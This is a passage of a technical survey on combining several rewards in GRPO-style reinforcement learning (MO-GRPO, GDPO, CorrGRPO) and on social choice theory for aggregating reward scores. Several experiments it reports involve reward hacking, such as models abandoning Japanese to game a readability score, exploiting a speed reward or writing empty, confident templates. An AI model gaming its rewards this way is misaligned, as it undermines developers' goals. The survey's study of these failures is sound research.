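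The geometric mean is closer to Wang and colleagues' method, because its logarithm is the average of the inputs' logarithms. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it in molecule design and describes it as a differentiable logical "AND". The geometric mean needs positive inputs with a meaningful zero, which $\sigma(r_i - r_{i,\text{ref}})$ supplies. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, gets positive inputs by rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 within a group of candidates and then raising the lowest values to a small positive floor. The worst candidate on each objective always gets the floor value, even if it is almost as good as the best. With two equally weighted objectives and a floor of 0.01, getting the floor value instead of 1 on one objective cuts a candidate's combined reward to a tenth.

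## Normalizing each reward within a group of sampled responses

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards, which removes the offset and scale of a single reward. With several rewards, developers usually add them and then standardize the total. This removes every offset but not the differences in scale, so the reward with the widest spread dominates the update. Several papers since 2025 propose per-reward normalization, which standardizes each reward separately before adding them. This also removes the differences in scale, but each reward's effective weight then depends on the prompt and on how far training has progressed.

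### What GRPO does to a summed reward

For one prompt, let $r_{ij}$ be reward $i$ for response $j$, let $\bar r_i$ be that reward's average over the group, and let $w_i$ be its weight. GRPO on the weighted sum gives response $j$ the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(r_{ij} - \bar r_i)}{s_{\text{total}}},$$

where $s_{\text{total}}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum within the group. Offsets cancel as they do with a single reward, but scale factors do not, because $s_{\text{total}}$ divides all the rewards by the same number.

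Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure each reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For equal weights and a very large group, their first theorem gives

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{l \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_l)}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

which is simply $\sigma_i/\sigma_{\text{total}}$ if the rewards are uncorrelated. Take two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

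These correlations determine how fast each reward improves. If a small training step multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta A}$ and renormalizes, the average of reward $i$ changes by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, A)$, which equals $\eta\,\sigma_i$ times its correlation with $A$. Training on reward 1 alone would give a correlation of 1, so adding reward 2 makes reward 1 improve a fifth as fast.

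If the two rewards conflict, training can lower the one with the smaller standard deviation. When their correlation is $\rho$, the numerator of the formula is $\sigma_1(\sigma_1 + \rho\,\sigma_2)$, which is negative when $\rho < -\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. In the example, this threshold is −0.2. At $\rho = -0.5$, reward 1 has a correlation of −0.33 with the advantage, so training lowers it even though it is part of the objective.

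### Standardizing before adding

MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO) moves the standardization inside the sum:

$$A_j^{\text{MO}} = \sum_i \frac{r_{ij} - \bar r_i}{s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ within the group. The second theorem shows that $K$ uncorrelated rewards now all have a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage. For the two rewards above, that is 0.71 each.

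Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying any reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the order of the advantages unchanged. But under GRPO, rescaling one reward can reverse the order of two responses.

Equal scales don't guarantee equal influence when the rewards are correlated. With two rewards whose correlation is $\rho$, each has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage, so at $\rho = -0.5$ each correlation is 0.5 and neither reward gets worse. With three or more, a reward can be negatively correlated with the advantage. If reward 1 has a correlation of −0.6 with each of two others, and those two have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, reward 1's correlation with the advantage is −0.16. Duplicated rewards count twice. If two of three rewards are identical and the third is unrelated, their correlations with the advantage are 0.89, 0.89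 and 0.45.

In the main experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was jReadability, a formula that penalizes difficult Japanese. Readability had the wider spread throughout GRPO training, and the two rewards were negatively correlated during MO-GRPO training. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained model to the untrained one. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean from the summed reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

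| Method | BLEURT | jReadability | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO training raised the readability score until the model stopped writing Japanese and answered in simple English instead, which contains no difficult Japanese words. One such answer scored 0.99. GRPO also lowered BLEURT for the other two base models, though the judge still preferred those models to their untrained versions. MO-GRPO had the highest preference rate for all three base models.

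Part of the problem was a faulty reward. In a parallel experiment on Chinese, 69% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's translations were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO and 15% for the untrained model. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the judge's preference for the GRPO-trained model rose from 33% to 72%, close to MO-GRPO's 74%.

Ichihara and colleagues ran another control to test whether the standard deviation has to come from each group. They computed one mean and one standard deviation per reward on older translation data and kept them fixed during training. This also prevented the model from exploiting readability, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than per-group normalization, but warn that the statistics differ between datasets.

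When two rewards conflict strongly, per-reward normalization can nearly stall training. In an instruction-following test, one reward came from a reward model that favours long answers, and the other was highest for answers within 10% of a reference length. With Llama, MO-GRPO moved the reward model's score from 5.26 to 5.28 and left the length reward at 0.42. GRPO raised the score to 5.56 but lowered the length reward to 0.37. Ichihara and colleagues think staying close to the untrained model is the right outcome here. A developer who wanted better answers and could accept some extra length would disagree, and would need unequal weights, which Ichihara and colleagues leave to future work.

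### GDPO and its batch step

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, propose nearly the same method under the name Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. Each update takes four steps:

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses to every prompt in the batch and compute each reward for each response.
2. Standardize each reward within each prompt's group.
3. Multiply the standardized rewards by their weights and add them up for each response.
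4. Standardize these sums over the whole batch, and use the results as advantages.

MO-GRPO lacks the last step. Because the sums already average zero within each group, subtracting the batch mean changes nothing, so the step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. This preserves the balance between rewards but keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, since the sum of $n$ uncorrelated standardized rewards has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. Some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge without this step.

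They argue for GDPO because it preserves distinctions that GRPO loses, rather than because of scale. For example, suppose two groups each contain two responses, scored by two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. The total rewards are 0 and 1 in the first group, and 0 and 2 in the second. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, although the better response meets one requirement in the first group and two in the second. After step 3 of GDPO, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71 in the first group, but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

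In general, GDPO gives more weight to prompts on which the rewards agree. GRPO gives every group's advantages a standard deviation of 1. In GDPO, the sum of two equally weighted, normalized rewards has a standard deviation of 2 if the rewards agree perfectly, 1.41 if they are unrelated, 1 if only one varies, and 0 if they are exactly opposed.

Liu and colleagues also count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more than GRPO. But one of their examples is wrong. They say that three responses with equal totals can get non-zero advantages if one reward is 1, 1, 0 and the other is 0, 0, 1. The second reward is one minus the first, so with equal weights the standardized rewards cancel and every advantage is zero. A high count is not valuable in itself, because adding random noise to the rewards would raise it too.

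### Tool calling and mathematics

The tool-calling experiment trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software functions. A format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. A correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and measured how well the function names, parameter names and parameter values matched the right answer. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

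| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better at both sizes, though the gain in format at 3B was small. The 0% is more surprising, because dropping the division by the standard deviation changes neither the balance between the two rewards within a group nor the ranking of its responses. It does change how much each group counts. Suppose four responses are equally correct and only two have the right format. GRPO gives them advantages of about ±0.87, the same as in a group where two responses score 3 for correctness, two score −3, and all have the same format. Without the division, the advantages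 are ±0.5 in the first group and ±3 in the second. Groups that differ only in format therefore count a sixth as much as groups that differ only in correctness, which may be why the model never learned the format.

Dropping the standard deviation doesn't always lead to failure. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2, a released open model, also subtract only the group mean, and combine outcome rewards with length penalties and rewards for keeping to one language. If so, the ratio between two rewards' effective weights is the same on every prompt, and the developers have to set it through the rewards' raw scales.

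The mathematics experiment used two rewards with the same range, giving 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, equally accurate in one, and less accurate in four. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO was more accurate on all five benchmarks, but results for the two larger models were mixed. On AIME, a difficult competition, GDPO's accuracy was 2.3 to 6.3 points higher than GRPO's, but every model was less accurate after training with either method than before. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

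In all 15 combinations, fewer responses exceeded the length limit with GDPO than with GRPO. On AIME, for example, the rates for the 7-billion-parameter model were 0.2% with GDPO and 2.1% with GRPO. The two rewards have the same range, so a mismatch in nominal scale can't explain this difference. A more likely cause is how standardizing treats rare failures.

### An effective weight that depends on the prompt

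The effective weight is the factor that multiplies a raw reward once every normalization step has been taken into account. Before the batch step, per-reward normalization gives reward $i$ an effective weight of

$$\frac{w_i}{s_i(x)},$$

where $s_i(x)$ is its standard deviation among the current policy's responses to prompt $x$. With GRPO on the sum, the factor is $w_i/s_{\text{total}}(x)$. This also varies between prompts, but all rewards share the denominator, so a reward with twice the weight of another keeps that ratio everywhere. Under per-reward normalization the ratio changes with the prompt, and also during training as the policy's responses change.

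Binary rewards show how large the changes are. If a fraction $p$ of the responses succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A success then gets the advantage

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

| Success rate $p$ | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Effective weight for $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 4.13 |
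| 1 in 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 in 16 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 4.13 |

With the sample standard deviation, a single success among 16 responses has an advantage of 3.75. The effective weight is lowest when half of the responses succeed, and it doubles when only one succeeds or only one fails. If all succeed or all fail, the reward contributes nothing for that prompt.

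Suppose that eight of 16 responses are correct, 15 have the right format, and the two rewards have equal weights. A correct response in the wrong format gets $1 - 3.87 = -2.87$, while a wrong response in the right format gets $-1 + 0.26 = -0.74$. Training discourages the correct response far more, although both have a raw total of 1. If only eight responses had the right format, the two would tie. Even with fixed weights, the order of two responses therefore depends on which other responses the policy produced.

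The same arithmetic probably explains the results on length. Late in training almost every response is short enough, so one long response among 16 gets a length advantage of −3.87. This keeps pushing the rate of violations towards zero even after it has fallen to a level a developer might accept.

For binary rewards, the changing weights do at least serve a fixed goal. With a large group, the expected update on one prompt is the gradient of the success rate divided by the standard deviation, $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Before the batch step, per-reward normalization therefore increases

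$$\sum_i 2\,w_i \arcsin\sqrt{p_i(x)}$$

on each prompt. Raising a success rate from 0 to 10% adds 0.64 to this sum, as does raising it from 90% to 100%, while going from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20. Extra weight on rare successes can help with a hard task, because otherwise an easy reward that varies in every group would drown them out. Whether the last few percent of format compliance deserve the same emphasis is less clear. With more than two possible values the mean no longer determines the spread, so the updates generally don't follow the gradient of any fixed quantity.

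Rewards that nearly tie also get a large effective weight, which amplifies error as it does for a single reward.

### Lowering a weight and conditioning a reward

Liu and colleagues tested whether developers can control the balance by adjusting the weights. They kept the weight of correctness at 1, lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model each time. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO, and lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently raise it. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

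Liu and colleagues think the model learns to stay under the limit first, whatever the weights, because that is much easier than solving the problem. The normalization formulas suggest two more specific reasons. Under GDPO, halving the weight cuts the advantage of a single long response among 16 from −3.87 to −1.94, which is still nearly twice the size of the advantage for a correct answer to a problem that the model solves half the time. At a weight of 0.25 the two are about equal in size, which fits the point where behaviour changed.

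Under GRPO, the weight can cancel altogether. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, only the length reward varies, and

$$\frac{w\,(r_j - \bar r)}{w\, s} = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s}$$

for any positive weight $w$. The model then learns to give shorter wrong answers, at full strength, however little weight the developer put on length. GDPO keeps the weight in such a group. Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs also used dynamic sampling, which filters out prompts whose responses give no useful signal. If their filter looked at correctness alone, groups with only wrong answers never reached the update.

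In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a reward for speed. They trained diffusion language models, which can generate several tokens at once, to be correct and fast. When every sampled answer to a prompt was wrong, the speed reward alone determined which answers training encouraged, and the model often exploited it. They therefore discarded a prompt unless at least one of its answers was correct and its answers differed enough in speed.

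A more direct remedy is to *condition* one reward on another. Following earlier work, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to responses that were also correct. Without conditioning, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. With it, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer scores 1, and a short correct answer scores 2. The table shows the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

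| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| plain | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| plain | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| conditioned | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| conditioned | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning raised accuracy with both methods, and with GDPO the model finally did better than before training. Conditioning also led to more long responses, though still far fewer than the untrained model produced. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long responses, as intended.

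Conditioning also changes the effective balance between the two rewards, because a response can now earn the length reward only by being correct. If half of the answers are correct and half of those are short, the conditioned length reward correlates at 0.58 with correctness. By the formula for two standardized rewards, correctness then correlates at 0.89 with the advantage, compared with 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from giving correctness more weight.

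Liu and colleagues also used a conditioned length reward in their coding experiment. When the only other reward was for passing tests, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. After they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

### Changing only the denominator

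Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, also start from the observation that widely spread rewards dominate GRPO, but they change a different part of the formula. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances, so a widely spread reward largely determines the number that GRPO divides by. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations:

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_i (r_{ij} - \bar r_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,l} \rho_{il}} + \varepsilon}.$$

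Here $\rho_{il}$ is the correlation between rewards $i$ and $l$ within the group, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and the rewards already include their weights.

The numerator is the same as in GRPO, so CorrGRPO does not rebalance the rewards within a prompt. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the denominator falls from 5.10 to 1.41, which multiplies every advantage by 3.6, but the correlations between the rewards and the advantage remain 0.20 and 0.98. An appendix to *CorrGRPO* confirms that each prompt's reward gradient differs from the one under GRPO only in length, not in direction. The method can therefore change how much one prompt counts relative to another, but not which of two rewards prevails on a given prompt. It does preserve the ratio of weights the developer chose.

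Unlike GRPO, CorrGRPO is also sensitive to the common scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 multiplies its advantages by 10, because the correlations in the denominator don't change. If two rewards are perfectly negatively correlated within a group, their correlations sum to zero and only $\varepsilon$ remains in the denominator. If their spreads also differ, the numerator isn't zero and the advantages become very large.

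The coding experiments combined seven rewards, with weights from 0.05 for valid syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks, for four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
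| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO and GRPO are within 0.2 points of each other at three of the four sizes, and GDPO is 1.6 points ahead at the largest. In this test by another group, per-reward normalization gained little, and a method that does not rebalance the rewards did better than both. But the GDPO result depends on when the weights were applied. Standardizing a reward cancels any weight already applied to it, so valid syntax then counts as much as passing every test. If the GDPO runs used rewards that already included their weights, as in the formula above, the comparison was unfair to GDPO.

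Smaller updates could explain part of CorrGRPO's own gain. Each reward varies between 0 and its weight, so none of the seven can have a standard deviation much above 0.3. If the rewards' correlations are not negative, CorrGRPO's advantages are at most about 0.3 times GRPO's. Where training includes a KL penalty, this has an effect like making the penalty more than three times as strong. The policies trained with CorrGRPO did keep more varied outputs for longer, most clearly on the coding and agent-security tasks, where the rewards had small raw spreads. Running GRPO with a stronger KL penalty or a lower learning rate would test this explanation. Multiplying all of GRPO's rewards by a constant would not, because the constant cancels.

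CorrGRPO's average score on tool calling was 1.8 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO's for three models. Another test had agents do a user's task while resisting malicious instructions. A combined score for usefulness and security rose from 31.4% to 47.9% for one 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

Several of the seven coding rewards overlap, because code can't pass its tests unless it runs, and can't run unless it compiles. Per-reward normalization counts this overlap repeatedly. RDPO, another 2026 method that *CorrGRPO* describes, tries to prevent this by normalizing each reward through quantiles, then applying a whitening transformation to remove the correlations between the rewards before adding them.

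### Tests by groups that adopted the method

Three papers that use per-reward normalization for purposes of their own report what happened when they went back to summing first.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics without using correct answers. One reward measured how many of the model's sampled answers agreed with each other, and the other measured how confident the model was in its tokens. After 280 steps, accuracy was 67.2% with per-reward normalization and 46.5% with the summed reward. With the summed reward, confidence contributed a gradient to the update 10 to 20 times as large as the one from agreement. Per-reward normalization brought the two gradients to a similar size.

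The balance between rewards matters a great deal here because a model can maximize confidence by repeating an empty template that never reaches an answer. The agreement reward discourages this. Even with normalization, the model deteriorated from about step 240 unless Joarder and colleagues also restrained the small share of tokens that most reduced the variety of its outputs.

In the Apple paper *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, using rewards for the caption's accuracy, its coverage of a reference caption, and the quality of its language. The language reward counted only if the caption was between half and twice as long as the reference, which is another form of conditioning. The table shows how removing the normalization or the length condition affected scores for correctness and completeness (DCScore), usefulness for answering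 questions (CaptionQA), and preference in pairwise comparisons (CapArena).

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| Rewards summed before normalization | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| No length condition | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 |

Summing the rewards before normalizing them left the model worse on all three measures than it had been before training. All three rewards range from 0 to 1, so sharing a range does not make a raw sum safe. Removing the length condition lowered DCScore by almost as much, because the model then wrote very short captions to avoid mistakes. In this case, the design of the rewards mattered about as much as the normalization.

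The evidence in *LightningRL* is weaker. Without per-reward normalization, training on grade-school mathematics was noisier and slower, and the total reward peaked lower. Normalization also left fewer pairs of responses with nearly equal advantages, but that follows largely from how the method works and doesn't show that the extra distinctions were useful.

These ablations consistently show that a raw sum of rewards can fail badly, but they compare it with per-reward normalization. It would be more informative to compare that normalization with dividing each reward by its own fixed standard deviation, which also stops a widely spread reward from dominating and keeps the ratio between the effective weights the same on every prompt. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation test, fixed scaling did nearly as well as per-reward normalization.

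## What the weights mean, and what social choice theory says about common units

A developer who gives helpfulness a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1 could mean three things. The weights can be an *exchange rate*, so that one point of helpfulness is worth two points of brevity. They can be *shares of influence*, so that helpfulness affects training twice as strongly. Or they can express a *priority*, so that brevity matters only between equally helpful responses. Under each reading, a different one of the three responses below wins (in bold).

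| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity | Exchange rate (weighted raw sum) | Influence (weighted sum of z-scores) | Priority (place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.52 | **1** |
| b | 0.8 | 4 | 5.6 | **1.19** | 2 |
| c | 0 | 6 | **6.0** | −1.71 | 3 |

An exchange rate between two rewards depends on their units. If a new brevity model gives scores half as large, its weight has to double to keep the same trade-off. Shares of influence don't depend on the units, but saying that helpfulness counts "twice as strongly" as brevity is ambiguous. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and their z-scores are weighted 2 for helpfulness and 1 for brevity, their correlations with the combined reward are 0.89 and 0.45, a ratio of 2 to 1. Their shares of its variance are 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1.

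A strict priority uses only the order of the weights, not their size. Learned scores almost never tie, so a practical version needs a threshold. Choosing the response with the highest brevity score among those with a helpfulness of at least 0.7 gives b, but raising the threshold to 0.9 gives a. Conditioning one reward on another is also a kind of priority, and in the GDPO experiments it worked better than lowering the conditioned reward's weight.

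### Which rules survive which comparisons

Economists face the same problem when they combine people's utilities, because each person's utility has an arbitrary zero and unit. Their theorems also describe which aggregators make sense for reward models, with models in place of people and responses in place of states of society. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) covers rules that rank the options for every possible set of utilities. The ranking of two options must depend only on the utilities of those two (independence), and an option must rank above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody (the Pareto principle). D'Aspremont and Gevers then ask which of these rules give the same ranking after certain changes to the utilities.

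| Changes that must not affect the ranking | What the scores have in common | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| a separate offset and factor for each model | nothing | one model decides |
| a separate offset for each model, one shared factor | scale | the sum, if the rule treats models alike |
| one shared offset, a separate factor for each model | an arbitrary zero | one model decides |
| the same increasing function for all models | levels | the minimum with tie-breaking, under two further conditions |

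With two models, a short argument shows why a rule that treats them alike must rank by the sum of their scores. Suppose a scores 5 on model 1 and 1 on model 2, while b scores 2 and 4. If offsets are free, subtracting 2 from model 1's scores and 1 from model 2's must not change the ranking. Now a has 3 and 0, and b has 0 and 3, so the rule must rank them as tied. Raising either of a's scores then puts a ahead, by the Pareto principle, so the higher sum always wins. If the rule need not treat the models alike, weighted sums are also possible, as Roberts (2006) notes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*.

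The same example shows why no fair rule remains when each model's scale factor can also be chosen freely. Scores of 3 and 0 tie with 0 and 3, and doubling model 1's scores must preserve that tie, so 6 and 0 must also tie with 0 and 3. Then 6 and 0 would tie with 3 and 0, which violates the Pareto principle. The only remaining option is to let one model decide whenever it has a preference.

A shared zero, as in the third row of the table, doesn't help if the zero itself is arbitrary. Adding 10 to both models' scores, doubling model 2's, and then subtracting 10 from both leaves model 1's scores unchanged but turns model 2's score $r_2$ into $2r_2 + 10$. These changes are all permitted, and together they give model 2 a separate offset, so the case is the same as the first row.

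The minimum compares one model's score with another's, so it needs comparable levels, which for reward models means that both offset and scale must match, apart from changes that affect every model alike. The exact rule in the theorem is *leximin*, which compares the lowest scores and, if they tie, the next lowest. One of the two further conditions requires that models that give every response the same score do not influence the ranking. The other excludes the mirror-image rule, which favours the highest score.

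Some rules can't be used even when offsets and scales match. Roberts gives the example of a rule that treats utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. If only a shared offset and factor are arbitrary, that rule must also treat (10, 10) and (6, 18) as equally good, because doubling every distance from 10 changes nothing meaningful. A rule that penalizes large imbalances more than small ones therefore needs a scale that is fixed independently. The log-sigmoid sum has one, because its zero is a reference response and its unit is the log-odds of raters' choices. Relative to the references, scores of (0, 0) tie with (−1, 2.58). Doubling the second pair makes it rank below (0, 0), because no score on the second objective can make up for −2 on the first.

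Developers usually know something about the right exchange rate, even if they can't state it exactly. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) studies cases like this, which fall between full comparability and none. Roberts explains that Sen's approach allows a range of possible units and ranks two options only if every allowed choice of units gives the same order. In Sen's example, we can be confident that the Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained, without measuring either precisely.

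In the first example, if helpfulness keeps a weight of 2, response b wins for any brevity weight between 0.1 and 0.8. A developer who thinks the right brevity weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5 can therefore choose b without settling on an exact value. If the range is 0.5 to 1.5, the choice between b and c depends on the exact weight, but both beat a. Checking a range this way takes a few lines of code and shows whether the exact weight matters for a given set of responses.

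### Ensembles are not electorates

The theorems apply less directly to ensembles, whose members all estimate the same quantity. Ignoring a person's utility may be unjust, but leaving out an inaccurate reward model wrongs nobody. Relying on only the most accurate member can be sensible, and treating all members alike is a good idea only if they are about equally accurate.

A developer can also give ensemble members a common unit by fitting a temperature to each on the same held-out comparisons. This does not work for reward models for different objectives. Fitting temperatures does not fix the offsets, so such an ensemble belongs in the second row of the table, where the sum is meaningful but the minimum becomes meaningful only after the developer picks a reference.

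*Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) studies a case closer to an ensemble of multi-objective judges. Several observers disagree about how people's utilities compare, and their views must be merged into one set of comparisons. If the comparisons include ratios, then under mild conditions the merged utilities have a Cobb–Douglas form, a product of powers. If they cover only levels and differences, a single observer's views must determine the result. Five judges who each score helpfulness and harmlessness, and implicitly trade them off at different rates, pose much the same problem.

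### The Nash product

A rule from bargaining theory, the Nash product, needs neither common units nor common levels. It picks the response with the highest value of

$$\prod_i \big(r_i(x,y) - d_i(x)\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the score that objective $i$ gets if no agreement is reached. Adding an offset to a reward shifts $r_i$ and $d_i$ equally and so cancels, and positive scale factors never change the order of products.

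The theorems don't apply to the product because every comparison uses the *disagreement point*, the list of all the $d_i$, so the ranking of two responses no longer depends on their scores alone. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats Nash's solution as one way of normalizing utilities jointly. It notes that a normalization that respects the Pareto principle can be independent of irrelevant alternatives only if it is dictatorial.

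The disagreement point also determines how much each objective counts, in place of the weights. A small gain in reward $i$ raises the logarithm of the product by $1/(r_i - d_i)$ per point, so an objective counts for less when its disagreement value is far below the available scores. With the responses from the first example, three different disagreement points produce three different winners.

| Disagreement point (helpfulness, brevity) | a | b | c |
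|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, −1 | 1.2 | **5** | 1.4 |
| −5, −1 | 6 | 29 | **35** |
| −0.2, −30 | **36** | 34 | 7.2 |

In a negotiation, the disagreement point is what the parties get if they don't reach an agreement. Reward models have no natural disagreement point, so the developer must choose one, such as the score of a canned refusal or the starting policy's median score. The rule also has to exclude responses that score below the disagreement point on any objective, because the product of two negative factors is positive. With five unrelated objectives and medians as the disagreement point, only one response in 32 scores above all five medians, so a group of 16 samples would contain no eligible response on about 60% of prompts.

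### Equal ranges and equal variances

Dividing each reward by its range or its standard deviation can be seen as a proposal for a common unit, and people have made principled arguments for both.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) defends scaling by the range. Its rule rescales each person's utility so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the results. Moving from worst to best therefore counts the same for everyone. Dhillon and Mertens prove that this is the only rule that satisfies their weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, the conditions behind the best-known impossibility theorem for voting. The main change is to the independence axiom, which no longer requires the ranking to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another.

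Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend normalizing by variance. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give equally credible theories "equal say". They reject normalizing by range because the range depends only on the two most extreme values. Suppose a safety reward is 0 for half of the responses and 1 for the rest, while 98 of 100 helpfulness scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the other two are 10 and −10. After both are rescaled to a range of 1, safety has a standard deviation of 0.5 and helpfulness only 0.08, so safety dominates nearly every choice because of two unusual helpfulness scores.

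Their first argument for the variance treats a reward as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. A reward that scores all options equally has no influence on the choice, so they measure a reward's influence by its distance from the nearest such flat reward. For $n$ options, the straight-line distance is $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variance. This result depends on how distance is measured. Using the sum of the absolute differences leads to equal mean absolute deviations from the median, and using only the largest difference leads back to equal ranges.

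The second argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose a reward gets a tiny extra weight $p$. The extra weight can change the choice between two options only if they were nearly tied, and the chance that they were close enough is proportional to $p\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap this reward puts between them. If the choice changes, the gain measured by this reward is $\Delta$. The expected gain is therefore proportional to $p\,\Delta^2$, and averaging $\Delta^2$ over pairs of options gives twice the reward's variance. So if all the rewards have equal variance, the same small extra weight gives each one the same expected gain, measured in its own units.

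Both arguments concern influence, so they do not establish an exchange rate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They also raise the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. The objection seems stronger for reward models, since a developer has no reason to give harmlessness an equal say over soup recipes when every recipe is harmless.

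They partly meet this objection by distinguishing *narrow* normalization, which sets the units separately for each decision, from *broad* normalization, which sets them once over all the decisions one might face. Per-reward normalization in GDPO is narrow, while dividing by one standard deviation per model is broad. They prefer broad normalization because it lets some decisions matter more to one theory than to another. Broad normalization also avoids cycles. Suppose three rewards with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 score three responses as follows.

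| Response | Reward 1 (weight 0.4) | Reward 2 (weight 0.3) | Reward 3 (weight 0.3) | Weighted raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Standardizing within a group of two responses turns each reward model's two rewards into 1 and −1, whatever the gap between them, so the combined score becomes a weighted majority vote. In such groups, b beats a by 0.7 to 0.3, c beats b by 0.7 to 0.3, and a beats c by 0.6 to 0.4, which forms a cycle. With fixed units, the order is c, b, a.

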